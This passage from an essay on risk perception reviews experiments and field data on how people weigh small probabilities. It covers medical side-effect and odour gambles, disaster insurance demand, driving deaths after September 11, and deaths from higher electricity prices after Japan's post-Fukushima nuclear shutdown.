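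Suter and colleagues also estimated how strongly each person responded to probability, on a scale where 0 means treating all chances between impossible and certain alike and 1 means not flattening the differences between them at all. Among people who saw no prices, the average was 0.49 for choices about money and 0.34 for choices about medicines. On average, then, people responded less to probability in the medical choices but did not ignore it.

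Data on what people looked at also support the milder reading. In their later study, Pachur and colleagues hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen that participants had to click to open. For money, people opened outcome and probability boxes about equally often, 5.6 and 5.5 times per choice. For medicines, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times, so the share of clicks that went to probabilities fell only from 50 to 47 per cent. Even the people whose choices best fitted minimax opened a probability box more than four times per choice. They were almost certainly aware of the odds, though they may have given them little weight.

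The distinction affects how to help people choose better. If people overweight small probabilities, Pachur and colleagues reason, drawing less attention to them might help. If people disregard probability, making it more prominent should help, for instance by showing a grid of icons with a few coloured in.

### Outcomes without a price tag

Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov offered a different explanation in 2010, one that doesn't involve emotion. People can easily take 10 per cent of 25 francs, but not of insomnia, because a side effect doesn't come as a number. They may therefore give up on multiplying and compare the side effects instead. This resembles Oprea's argument about complexity. In one experiment, McGraw and his colleagues asked people to price a consumer item before valuing a chance of winning it. These people then responded to probability as strongly as they did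 with money.

Suter and colleagues tested whether missing numbers caused the gap by showing half of their participants each side effect alongside the price they had put on it themselves, such as "fever (15 francs)". These participants reversed their preferences just as often as the others and were no more likely to choose the option with the better expected value. The share who seemed to ignore probability was 22.5 per cent with prices and 31 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 40.

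This is good evidence that missing numbers don't fully explain the gap. But it depends on the prices being right, and they may be too low for the worst side effects. In the first study by Pachur and colleagues, the median student would pay 50 francs to avoid a week of memory loss and 10 francs to avoid a week of fatigue. Suppose Sofia gives those prices but would really find memory loss twenty times as bad as fatigue, rather than five. She has to choose between a 5 per cent chance of memory loss and a 40 per cent chance of fatigue. By her prices, the expected losses are 2.50 and 4 francs, so she should risk the memory loss. By her real feelings, the risk of memory loss is 2.5 times as bad, so she will choose the possible fatigue. The researchers will count this as a sign that she ignores probability, even though she weighed it correctly.

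Students said that each of the 12 side effects would upset them more than losing the amount they had offered to avoid it. Pachur and colleagues took this to confirm that side effects arouse more emotion than money, but students would also have answered this way if the amounts they offered were too low. Showing Sofia her price again would not help if she doesn't believe it is right.

The researchers' other checks don't settle the matter. Pachur and Galesic asked people for their prices twice and found no sign that unreliable answers explained the gap, but people can repeat a price that is too low. Pachur and colleagues also got similar results when they replaced the prices with ratings, from 1 to 10, of how upsetting each outcome would be. Memory loss averaged 9.5 and fatigue 4.1, so the two seemed even closer than they did in price. Similarly, in the version of prospect theory that Suter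 and colleagues fitted, a side effect with five times the price cannot count as more than five times as bad.

### Real smells and real money

The prices people state are more reliable when they may have to pay them. In *Money does not stink*, von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne (2020) had 60 students in Geneva smell eight unpleasant odours, including old socks, sweat and faeces. The students said how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a full minute. They then chose between gambles that risked exposure to different odours, and between matching gambles that risked losing money. At the end, the researchers picked one of each student's decisions at random and carried it out.

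The researchers dropped 12 students who had not given enough different prices above zero. In most choices, the remaining 48 could take either a worse outcome with a lower probability or a milder one with a higher probability. They took the worse but less likely outcome 72 per cent of the time for money and 56 per cent for odours. They picked the option with the better expected value 77 per cent of the time for money and 69 per cent for odours.

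This pattern does not fit the explanation that people answered carelessly because they found odours harder to think about. Careless answers would pull every result towards an even split, so where most people refused to risk the worse outcome for money, more of them should have risked it for odours. Instead, people were less willing to risk the worse odour whether the matching money gamble was popular or unpopular.

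The students played out a selected decision for real. Of the 35 whose selected decision was an odour gamble, 11 lost, as did one of the 18 with a money gamble. The 11 who lost odour gambles could pay their stated price to avoid smelling the odour, but seven chose to smell it. If they had set their prices far too low, as Sofia did, most of them should have preferred to pay. The sample is small, but the result suggests that mistaken prices do not explain the whole gap.

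Even here, people didn't ignore probability. The weighting curve for odours had the usual bent shape and was close to the curves earlier researchers had found for money. With money, though, these students were more sensitive to probability than people in most experiments. Von Helversen and colleagues suggest this may be because the same four amounts kept recurring while the probabilities changed, which made the probabilities stand out.

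Von Helversen and colleagues describe mixed results from other experiments with real outcomes. In one, people who could see and smell freshly baked cookies were as willing to gamble for them at poor odds as at good ones, but another team failed to replicate this. In an experiment with shopping vouchers, responses differed most from responses to money when the vouchers were dull, not when they were exciting. Gregory Berns and colleagues gave people real electric shocks in two studies and found probability-weighting curves much like the usual ones for money. They had no money group of their own, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people facing a real shock stop caring about its probability.

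### Why fear might blunt the response to probability

If fear does have this effect, it may be because feelings respond more to the thought of an outcome than to its likelihood. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a shock after being told how strong and how likely it was. Their bodies reacted more to the prospect of a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference. In another study, the prices people put on risky investments depended on the probabilities, but their reported worry hardly did. Probability may therefore affect feelings less than it affects choices.

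People may have been paying to avoid the worry as well as the shock, like travellers who stay off planes to avoid an anxious flight. That could explain why they paid as much as $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock, but not why they paid so little to avoid a 99 per cent chance. If avoiding the worry was worth about $7 to them at any probability, and avoiding the shock itself another $13, they should have paid nearly $20 when the shock was almost certain, but they paid $10.

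Another proposal is that emotion uses up mental capacity, so that people fall back on a simpler rule. Philips and colleagues reasoned that hurrying people should then widen the affect gap. They told about half their participants to decide as fast as they could, which cut the median time per choice from 4.8 to 3.0 seconds. About 61 per cent of people in both groups seemed to ignore probability in medical choices. The expected-value rule still fitted over 80 per cent of people in the money choices.

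That counts against the proposal, but not decisively, because the time pressure may have been too mild to tax participants. The hurried group did not report significantly more stress than the others, and time pressure did not significantly change which rule participants followed, even in choices about money.

Philips and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they describe as speculation. People may choose medicines to avoid regret, since someone who accepts a small risk of memory loss and then suffers it may blame herself more than if she had accepted a large risk of fatigue. Or the side effect may draw attention away from the number beside it, which would fit the small shift in clicks that Pachur and colleagues recorded.

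Suter and colleagues tested a model that combines careful calculation with a feeling that depends only on whether an outcome is possible. The feeling had more than twice as much weight in medical choices as in money choices, but the model did not predict people's decisions any better than simpler theories did. So the experiments fairly consistently show a gap between the two kinds of choice, but they don't show what causes it.

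### From side effects to catastrophes

The side effects in these studies last about a week, and the odours last a minute. In the first study by Pachur and colleagues, the median student would pay between 10 and 50 francs to avoid a side effect. The lowest probability in the medical choices was 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 times higher than one in a million. The arsenic experiments combined a deadly outcome with a one-in-a-million risk, but only a few dozen students in each city read the vivid description. Sandman and colleagues also used a one-in-a-million risk, but they measured how threatened people felt and whether they intended to act, not what they would pay.

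Suter and colleagues tested whether stronger fear has a larger effect by comparing more and less upsetting outcomes of the same kind. People responded less to probability when the outcome was more upsetting. But the more upsetting monetary losses were also much bigger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so people may have been reacting to the size of the stakes rather than to their feelings. For side effects, the difference was small, 0.22 against 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1.

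All these outcomes would also affect the person choosing. A catastrophe would mostly kill strangers, and someone who thinks hard about her own insomnia may feel little about a million deaths. The experiments don't show whether she would weigh the probability of a catastrophe more carefully or ignore the danger altogether.

These experiments also rely on people accepting the probability they are given. Sunstein thought probability neglect explained much of why the public worries more than experts about hazards such as nuclear power. But the opponents of nuclear power whom Slovic and his colleagues surveyed thought a serious accident was likely, so they disagreed with the official figures rather than neglecting them. To show neglect, researchers would have to find people who accepted the experts' probability and stayed just as worried when it fell.

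## Insurance against rare disasters

Someone who buys insurance pays a small, certain amount to avoid a large, unlikely loss. A person who overweights small probabilities should therefore be eager to buy it. Prospect theory's 1992 formulas predict that she would pay about $1.02 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $40, although the expected loss is only 40 cents. Insurance tests this more cleanly than electric shocks or side effects do, because both the loss and the price are sums of money.

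However, people may pay more than the expected loss without overweighting the risk. Suppose a woman has $250,000 in wealth, half of it in her house, and losing half her wealth would hurt her equally however rich she was. If the house has a 1 in 200 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $625, but under expected utility theory she could pay up to $865 for insurance. By the same reasoning, she would pay less than a hundredth of a cent above the expected loss to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $40. High bids to avoid small losses are therefore better evidence of overweighting than high bids to insure a house.

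Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with the same 1 in 200 risk of fire. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover. That is far less than the roughly $1,900 that the 1992 formulas predict. It is 12 per cent more than the expected loss, and an ordinary dislike of large losses could easily explain the difference. The students may also have based their answers on a rough idea of what fire insurance costs.

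### Bids at a 1 per cent risk

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance with real money over many rounds. In the first experiment, each person could lose $4, with a probability that ranged from 1 to 90 per cent, so the expected loss ranged from 4 cents to $3.60. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. This pattern is called bimodal demand because a graph of the bids has two peaks.

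A zero bid means little at such low stakes, since someone who rounds 4 cents down to zero loses almost nothing. In the second experiment, McClelland and his colleagues kept the probability at 1 per cent but raised the loss to $40, making the expected loss 40 cents. The bids split in much the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds, so rounding and first-round confusion are unlikely to explain it.

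If a loss has a 1 per cent chance in each round, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) that it never happens in 50 rounds. People who bid nothing would often have seen no reason to change their minds, which may help explain why the two groups still differed after 50 rounds. The high bidders had more reason to change, since most of them would have paid round after round for protection they didn't need.

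An average can misrepresent such data. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people each face an expected loss of $10, and that 40 bid $0 for protection and 60 bid $25. The mean bid is $15, so a researcher who reported only the mean would conclude that people modestly overvalue protection, though none of the 100 does. If 70 had bid $0 and 30 had bid $25, the mean would have been $7.50, and the researcher would have concluded that people undervalue protection. The median is no better, since it would be $25 in the first case and $0 in the second.

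### Large rare losses and small common ones

Earlier experiments had suggested that most people don't want insurance against rare losses. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1977) described urns each holding 1,000 red and blue balls. A player who drew a blue ball lost points unless she had bought insurance. The loss was 1,000 points in an urn with one blue ball and 4 points in an urn with 250. The insurance premium always equaled the expected loss of 1 point.

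Prospect theory's formulas predict that people would pay about 4.4 points to insure against the first urn and about 1 point for the second. Participants instead bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) reports that more than 700 people took part in these games. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the number and order of the urns or offered insurance at a subsidised price.

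The urn players risked only imaginary points, so the researchers also designed a computer game in which people ran a farm for about five hours, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance against natural hazards. Players were twice as likely to insure against some of the most probable losses as against some of the least probable. The results were similar whether players earned an hourly wage or were paid based on how well their farms did.

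Other researchers had trouble repeating the urn result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure*, describes a 1980 study by Hershey and Schoemaker that used money instead of points and found the opposite preference. In 1994 Loubergé and Outreville found that people preferred to insure against rare, large losses when the questions came one at a time. When the questions came in a group, between 40 and 60 per cent bought insurance whatever the probability.

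Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna similar problems, but with losses in money and each probability described as a number of losses per thousand. The table shows his results for insurance priced at the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (points) | Loss in Theil's study (money) | Theil's students who preferred to insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
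| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the urn result was an artefact of how Slovic and his colleagues presented the problem. He pooled the answers of 491 people from three studies and found that their decisions varied with the format of the probabilities and losses, but not with whether the questions came in a group. That analysis covered only four groups of people, who also differed in country and decade, so it can't show which feature mattered. But his own results show that the preference for insuring small, likely losses is not general. They don't explain why about 40 per cent of his students turned down fairly priced insurance against the largest loss.

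Economists later ran an experiment with real losses. Participants earned $60 by answering quiz questions, then decided whether to insure that money in 18 gambles, one of which would count. For the same expected loss and mark-up, they bought more insurance when the loss was less likely. So if people buy too little disaster insurance in real life, low probability alone is unlikely to be the reason.

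In *Buying Insurance for Disaster-Type Risks*, Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000) also found fairly sensible behaviour. People were more likely to buy insurance when the loss became more likely, the amount at stake rose or the price fell. This is consistent with the quiz experiment, because making a loss more likely without making it smaller also raises the expected loss.

### A split among Dutch homeowners

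Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, looked for the flood probability at which people start paying for insurance. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine a house that could suffer €60,000 of flood damage, with no government compensation. The homeowners stated the most they would pay for full cover at nine yearly flood probabilities, from 1 in 10,000 to 95 per cent.

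In Robinson and Botzen's study, 783 people were willing to pay something for insurance at a probability of 1 in 10,000, where the expected loss is €6. Another 131 started paying at 1 in 1,000, 37 at 1 in 100, and 31 only at higher probabilities. The remaining 59 never paid. Robinson and Botzen left out those 59 when they reported that 79.7 per cent of people paid at the lowest probability. Including them lowers the figure to 75 per cent.

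A quarter of these homeowners offered nothing for protection against a 1 in 10,000 flood. The analysis of thresholds doesn't show how much the others would pay, and offers of €5 and €500 would imply opposite attitudes to the risk. In a related paper, the same researchers found that Dutch homeowners who were inclined to buy would pay well above the expected loss. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found that in an experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

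### Homeowners beside rivers and fault lines

The American government began selling subsidised flood insurance in 1969. In the first four years, fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought it voluntarily. This was partly because people could buy it only if their community joined the programme, and fewer than 3,000 of 21,000 flood-prone communities did. But Rapid City, South Dakota, had joined by April 1971, and it had only 29 policies in force when a flood caused $163 million of damage there in June 1972.

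Earthquake insurance sold no better in California, where private companies had offered it since 1916. Eight months after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, one insurer advertised it in newspapers and on television. The company sold 61 policies the following month and an average of 17 a month after that.

Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in areas at risk of flooding and 1,006 in areas at risk of earthquakes. They chose samples in which about half the people had insurance so that they could compare the insured with the uninsured. Many of the homeowners didn't know that they could buy insurance, or had the terms wrong. Many also had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. Even those with definite estimates often didn't make the decisions that expected utility theory would predict from those estimates.

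People with insurance thought a disaster was more likely than uninsured people did. They may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had already done. The researchers thought it more likely that the beliefs came first, because probability had also affected decisions in the laboratory, where the researchers controlled it. If so, many uninsured homeowners underestimated the danger, the reverse of Ruth's mistake about the chemical depot. Their refusal to insure would then be little evidence of how they would weigh the true probability if they believed it.

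Going without earthquake insurance was also easier to defend than going without flood insurance. A typical earthquake policy had a deductible of 5 per cent of the cover, or $2,500 on a $50,000 policy. Earthquake victims in the survey who could estimate their worst loss put it at $1,366 on average. Most of them would have received nothing from such a policy. The reason to buy one was to cover a much worse earthquake than almost any of them had experienced. Flood victims' worst losses averaged $7,446, and the government subsidised flood insurance premiums.

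Americans were willing to insure against some rare disasters. Kunreuther and his colleagues point out that travellers bought a great deal of flight insurance, although it cost more than ordinary life insurance. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote the foreword to their book, recalled trying to buy insurance against ruinous medical bills. He would gladly have paid several times the expected loss, but the available policy covered at most $15,000 a year. He blamed this partly on cautious insurers and partly on a lack of demand from other customers.

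### Why some offer nothing and others offer so much

The best-known explanation of the zero bids is the threshold account, in which people treat any risk below a certain probability as if it were zero. Someone whose threshold is 1 in 500 will ignore a 1 in 1,000 risk of flood, however destructive the flood would be and however cheap the insurance. Kunreuther and his colleagues gave a sensible reason for having a threshold. People have only a "finite reservoir of concern", and anyone who worried about every remote danger would get nothing else done.

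If this is right, describing the same risk over a longer period should increase demand. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 22 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, say that lengthening the period increased demand in their laboratory experiments. Robinson and Botzen cite a later study in which people rated a 33 per cent chance of flooding in 40 years as riskier than a 1 per cent chance in one year, although the two are equivalent. Combining several risks in one policy should also increase demand, but it did so in one experiment and reduced demand in another.

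A threshold can't explain the high bids. They may occur because people who don't dismiss a risk overweight it, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested. Small differences between thresholds could then produce large differences between bids. If Anna's threshold is just below 1 per cent and Ben's is just above it, she would pay more than the expected loss to insure against a 1 per cent risk and he would pay nothing, even though their attitudes to risk may be nearly the same.

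Worry could explain the high bids more directly. In the experiment by Schade and colleagues, worry influenced what people would pay much more than their own probability estimates did, at least when the probability was ambiguous. Raising an ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on payments. This is among the stronger evidence for probability neglect because large sums were at stake. The same result with exact probabilities would be stronger still, since people may reasonably discount a number they have been told is uncertain.

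Robinson and Botzen found a much weaker link. Homeowners who worried about flooding, or who expected to regret being uninsured, tended to start paying at lower probabilities, but the two feelings together accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in that threshold. The homeowners answered the questions about feelings after making their insurance decisions, so some who had just offered a lot of money for flood cover might have described themselves as worried to make sense of their offer.

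It can also be reasonable to refuse insurance because learning about it takes effort. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) assume that people maximise expected utility but have to spend time or money to learn the true probability of a rare event. If a homeowner guesses that her expected flood loss is $6 a year, even an hour spent comparing policies may seem like more trouble than it's worth, so she never discovers that her guess was far too low. This explanation fits the confused homeowners in the 1978 survey well, but not the people who offered nothing for insurance in laboratory experiments where they were told the exact probability.

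The US National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997) describes how interest in insurance rises after a severe flood or earthquake, but that interest doesn't always last. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*, Americans took out 841,000 new flood policies in 2001, of which 73 per cent were still in force after one year and 49 per cent after two. Some of those owners must have moved house, but others may have felt that they had wasted their money, since Kunreuther and Slovic found that people tend to see insurance as an investment that pays off only when they make a claim.

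Expected government aid may put some people off buying insurance, but it can't be the main cause of the zero bids. Many economists reasonably suspected that people went without insurance because they expected the government to rescue them. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, for example, the government approved $1.2 billion in disaster loans and forgave over $540 million of that. Yet a large number of the uninsured homeowners in the 1978 survey expected no federal help, and some of Robinson and Botzen's participants refused to insure even though they were told the government would pay nothing.

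### An average across 38 studies

Mankai, Marchand and Le (2023), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, combined 38 studies that asked people how much they would pay to insure against losses of property, crops or money with a probability of 5 per cent or less. After dropping the most extreme results, they had 65 estimates, each the average amount one group would pay. They divided each estimate by the group's expected loss, so a value of 1 means the group would pay exactly its expected loss on average.

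| Estimates | Number | Average payment divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65 | 0.87 |
| Surveys | 40 | 0.64 |
| Experiments | 25 | 1.46 |
| Laboratory experiments only | 8 | 1.78 |
| China | 21 | 0.45 |
| Germany | 13 | 1.59 |
| Netherlands | 12 | 1.02 |

The overall figure of 87 per cent, which seems to show that people slightly undervalue insurance, depends heavily on how many of the studies were surveys and how many were experiments. People in surveys offered about two-thirds of the expected loss, while people in experiments offered about one and a half times the expected loss. With more experiments and fewer surveys, the overall average could easily have been above 100 per cent.

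The 65 averages also have two peaks, with 71 per cent below 1 and 14 per cent above 2. This split is different from the one McClelland and colleagues found among individual bidders, because each average combines all the offers in one study. If everyone in one study offered 90 per cent of the expected loss, while in another half offered nothing and half offered 180 per cent, the two studies would have the same average.

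Mankai and colleagues found that people offered more for insurance, relative to the expected loss, when researchers told them the probability. When the probability was stated, relative offers tended to be higher for lower probabilities. Both results fit the description–experience gap and the idea that people overweight small stated probabilities. When researchers didn't state the probability, they had to estimate the expected loss themselves from past damage or insurers' prices. A farmer who offered half of that estimate may have thought the danger was half as likely as the researchers did, so a low offer can reflect how likely people think a disaster is as well as how much weight they give that probability.

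These comparisons are also statistically fragile. Mankai and colleagues used 23 features of the studies to explain 65 averages, fewer than three per feature. Laboratory experiments with students differ from surveys of farmers in many ways besides whether participants are told the odds, and 65 averages are too few to reliably separate the effects of those differences.

Zero offers are also hard to interpret, because some people offer nothing as a protest. A man who thinks the government should pay for flood damage may answer "$0" even though he would value the protection. About four in ten of the estimates came from studies that accounted for such answers. Including them lowers the average and makes people seem less concerned about the risk than they are.

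### From a bid to a policy

The amounts people say they would pay for insurance usually suggest more demand than insurers see. There is only weak evidence that this is because the money is imaginary. Mankai and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that gave people a financial reason to answer honestly and studies that didn't. Robinson and Botzen offered real incentives to 624 of their homeowners and none to the other 417, and the two groups became willing to pay at similar probabilities. The incentives were small, though, since the researchers would pay only one of the 624, at 1 per cent of the sums in the experiment.

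A bigger difference is that the question draws attention to the danger. A participant in an experiment learns that a flood is possible, how likely it is, what it would cost and that insurance is available. A homeowner has to find all this out herself, and many in the 1978 survey never had. She then has to find a seller, understand the exclusions and keep paying every year. Any of these steps can stop her, even if she would have bid generously in a laboratory.

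She may also doubt that the insurer will pay. Mankai and colleagues note that people offer roughly 20 per cent less for a policy when the insurer might default or dispute the claim. Overweighting small probabilities can increase demand for insurance, but it can also reduce demand if customers exaggerate the small chance that the insurer will not pay.

The split in bids helps to explain why subsidies did so little for flood insurance. In the invented example, where 40 people bid $0 and 60 bid $25, an insurer sells 60 policies whether it charges $13 or $5, which is half the expected loss. An official who looked only at the mean bid of $15 would expect the price cut to raise sales much more than it does.

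Sales figures became harder to interpret after 1973, when Congress required many buyers in flood-prone areas to have flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. There were more than a million residential policies by July 1977, but this growth reflected the new rules more than any increase in fear. Even so, only about 20 per cent of the victims of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had flood insurance, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. The Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that 17 per cent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had it.

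### Claims about people in general

Some people bid nothing for insurance against a rare disaster and others bid several times the expected loss, so these results count against saying that people in general either overreact or underreact. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe could be similarly divided, which an average would not show. Researchers who want to make a general claim need to report the share of people in each group, which seems to change with the hazard and the wording of the question.

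The same person may belong to both groups. A traveller who buys flight insurance at the airport may own an uninsured house beside a river. Kunreuther and his colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's insurance decisions are inconsistent across situations with different probabilities of loss, and that their choices between gambles don't predict whether they will buy insurance. So someone's indifference to floods is poor evidence of how she will respond to another unlikely danger.

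Arrow asked whether governments should give little weight to improbable disasters if citizens do so in their own lives, and he thought the implications for nuclear safety were obvious. But many Americans in the 1970s ignored floods and feared reactors, and low probability alone can't explain both reactions. A homeowner's failure to buy flood insurance also doesn't show that she would want officials to ignore floods, since she may never have learned how likely one was.

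A warning that helps people who would pay nothing for insurance may mislead those who would already pay for it. When Schade and colleagues gave people ambiguous probabilities instead of exact ones, fewer offered nothing for insurance, but the rest offered even more.

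## Behaviour and policy after real catastrophes

After terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed some 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) argued that some of them drove instead and died on the roads. He cites a figure that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

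### Road deaths after September 11

Gigerenzer looked in national statistics for signs that people had switched from flying to driving, because nobody had recorded how many drove out of fear. Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12 per cent lower in December. He reasoned that if frightened travellers were driving instead, road traffic should rise suddenly after the September 11 attacks and fall back as memories faded. The increase should be largest on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving. The table shows how miles driven changed from a year earlier.

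| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The sudden rise and the sharp initial jump on rural interstates both fit his hypothesis. The return to normal is less clear, because the baseline for the last row is the first winter after the attacks, when traffic was already unusually heavy. By these figures, traffic on all roads was still about 3.5 per cent higher than two years earlier, whereas two years of growth at the early 2001 rate would have added only 1.8 per cent.

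Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000, adding nine crashes to each average because early 2001 had been slightly worse than usual. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002. The excess was 1,505 fatal crashes and 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. He stressed that this was an estimate because he could not rule out every other explanation.

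Extra driving probably doesn't account for all of these deaths. Americans normally had about 3,000 fatal crashes a month, so the surplus was about 4 per cent. Traffic grew only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, so if each mile was as dangerous as usual, the extra miles explain about half the surplus.

### Fear, stress or airport queues

Three Cornell professors, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, estimated that there were 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, compared with the roughly 112 a month that Gigerenzer's figures imply for the last quarter of 2001. The Cornell team allowed for trends, weather and road conditions. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that the most important step was to compare deaths in commercial and non-commercial vehicles. Deaths rose only in non-commercial vehicles, whereas bad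 weather would have killed more lorry drivers too. The team attributed about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths, a little over half, to extra miles driven.

Other researchers projected the trend in road deaths from early 2001 forward and found 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of the year. However, most of these occurred on local roads, which would be surprising if the cause were people driving instead of flying.

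Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe a more direct challenge by Su and colleagues. Between 1970 and 2004, monthly driving grew by an average of 2.91 per cent year on year, so the rise after the September 11 attacks was about normal. Su and colleagues found that road deaths had increased significantly only in the Northeast, where the attacks took place. Traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs also rose there. They concluded that stress had made people drive badly. If so, the attacks still led to deaths on the roads, but not because people misjudged the risks of flying and driving.

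Other evidence also suggests that stress can increase traffic deaths. Harvard Medical School's *Traffic Accidents Increase Day After Mass Shooting* reports that American traffic deaths rose by 14.3 per cent on the day after mass shootings, but did not rise after shooting incidents in which nobody died. Few people have a reason to drive instead of fly after a shooting, so a switch from flying is unlikely to explain the rise.

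In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded to Su's team with data from each state. In the last three months of 2001, the average state's monthly driving per inhabitant was 27.2 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with a typical rise of 9.9 miles. Miles of major highway per inhabitant, their measure of how easily people could drive, was a better predictor of where driving rose more than closeness to New York, their stand-in for fear. Deaths tended to rise where driving rose, and not especially near New York, but changes in driving explained less than a fifth of the variation in deaths between states. Deaths per mile also increased, by 10.7 per cent in the Northeast, so stress may have contributed.

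None of these researchers measured travellers' fear. Gigerenzer inferred it from when the change occurred and which roads people used, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer from where driving increased, and the Cornell team from who died. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of Gigerenzer's first study of the subject, raises the possibility that he committed the "ecological fallacy" of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals, since the people who drove more may not have been those who stopped flying.

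Even those who did switch from flying to driving may have been avoiding airport queues. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an estimate that delays and costs from new security procedures led to at least 500 extra road deaths a year. Those deaths would result from the government's reaction to terrorism, even if no traveller was afraid.

### Madrid and London

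On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, examined whether Spaniards then avoided trains, drove more and had more fatal accidents, as was reported of Americans who avoided flying after September 11. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but highway traffic and fatal accidents also fell.

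One possible reason is that Spain had fewer cars, 586 per 1,000 people compared with 808 in the United States. Public transport was also better, which may have helped people return to the trains quickly. Spaniards had lived through decades of terrorist attacks as well, so another one may have shocked them less.

London had also experienced decades of bombings, but Ayton and his colleagues did find a reaction there. On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. The researchers used data from other years to predict how much people would have travelled without the attacks. Over the following nine months, Londoners made 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than predicted, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6 per cent higher. In the second half of 2005, there were 214 more cycling casualties than predicted, an increase of 15.4 per cent. Car casualties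 did not rise. The underground was running normally again by early August and had no new security queues, so inconvenience is a less likely explanation for the change in travel than it was in America.

Most of the 214 casualties were injuries. At the usual rate for London cyclists, about 16 deaths and 3,452 injuries a year, they would include about one death. The secondary death toll in London was therefore tiny compared with that of the bombings, whereas Gigerenzer's estimate for America was more than half the number killed in the attacks.

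These cases suggest that the harm done by avoiding a danger depends heavily on what people do instead. A frightened traveller is probably safer if she cancels her trip, but not if she drives across the country instead of flying.

### Replacing nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within 14 months the country had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because they could not afford to keep warm.

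Electricity prices rose by different amounts at different times. By the end of 2014 they were up 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. Neidell and his colleagues calculated that a 10 per cent price rise led households to use about 3 per cent less electricity, with a stronger response in winter than in summer. They examined monthly deaths in 21 large cities and found that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They attributed about 320 deaths a year to higher prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Applying the same rate to the whole of Japan gave over 4,500 deaths.

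For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the deaths they attributed to higher prices in the 21 cities. Their conclusion that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national figure, which rests on the assumption that people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way.

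They also seem to attribute the whole price increase to the shutdown. But nuclear power had supplied only 3 per cent of Chugoku's electricity, so replacing it can hardly explain a 15 per cent rise there. Oil was expensive during those years, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the shutdown.

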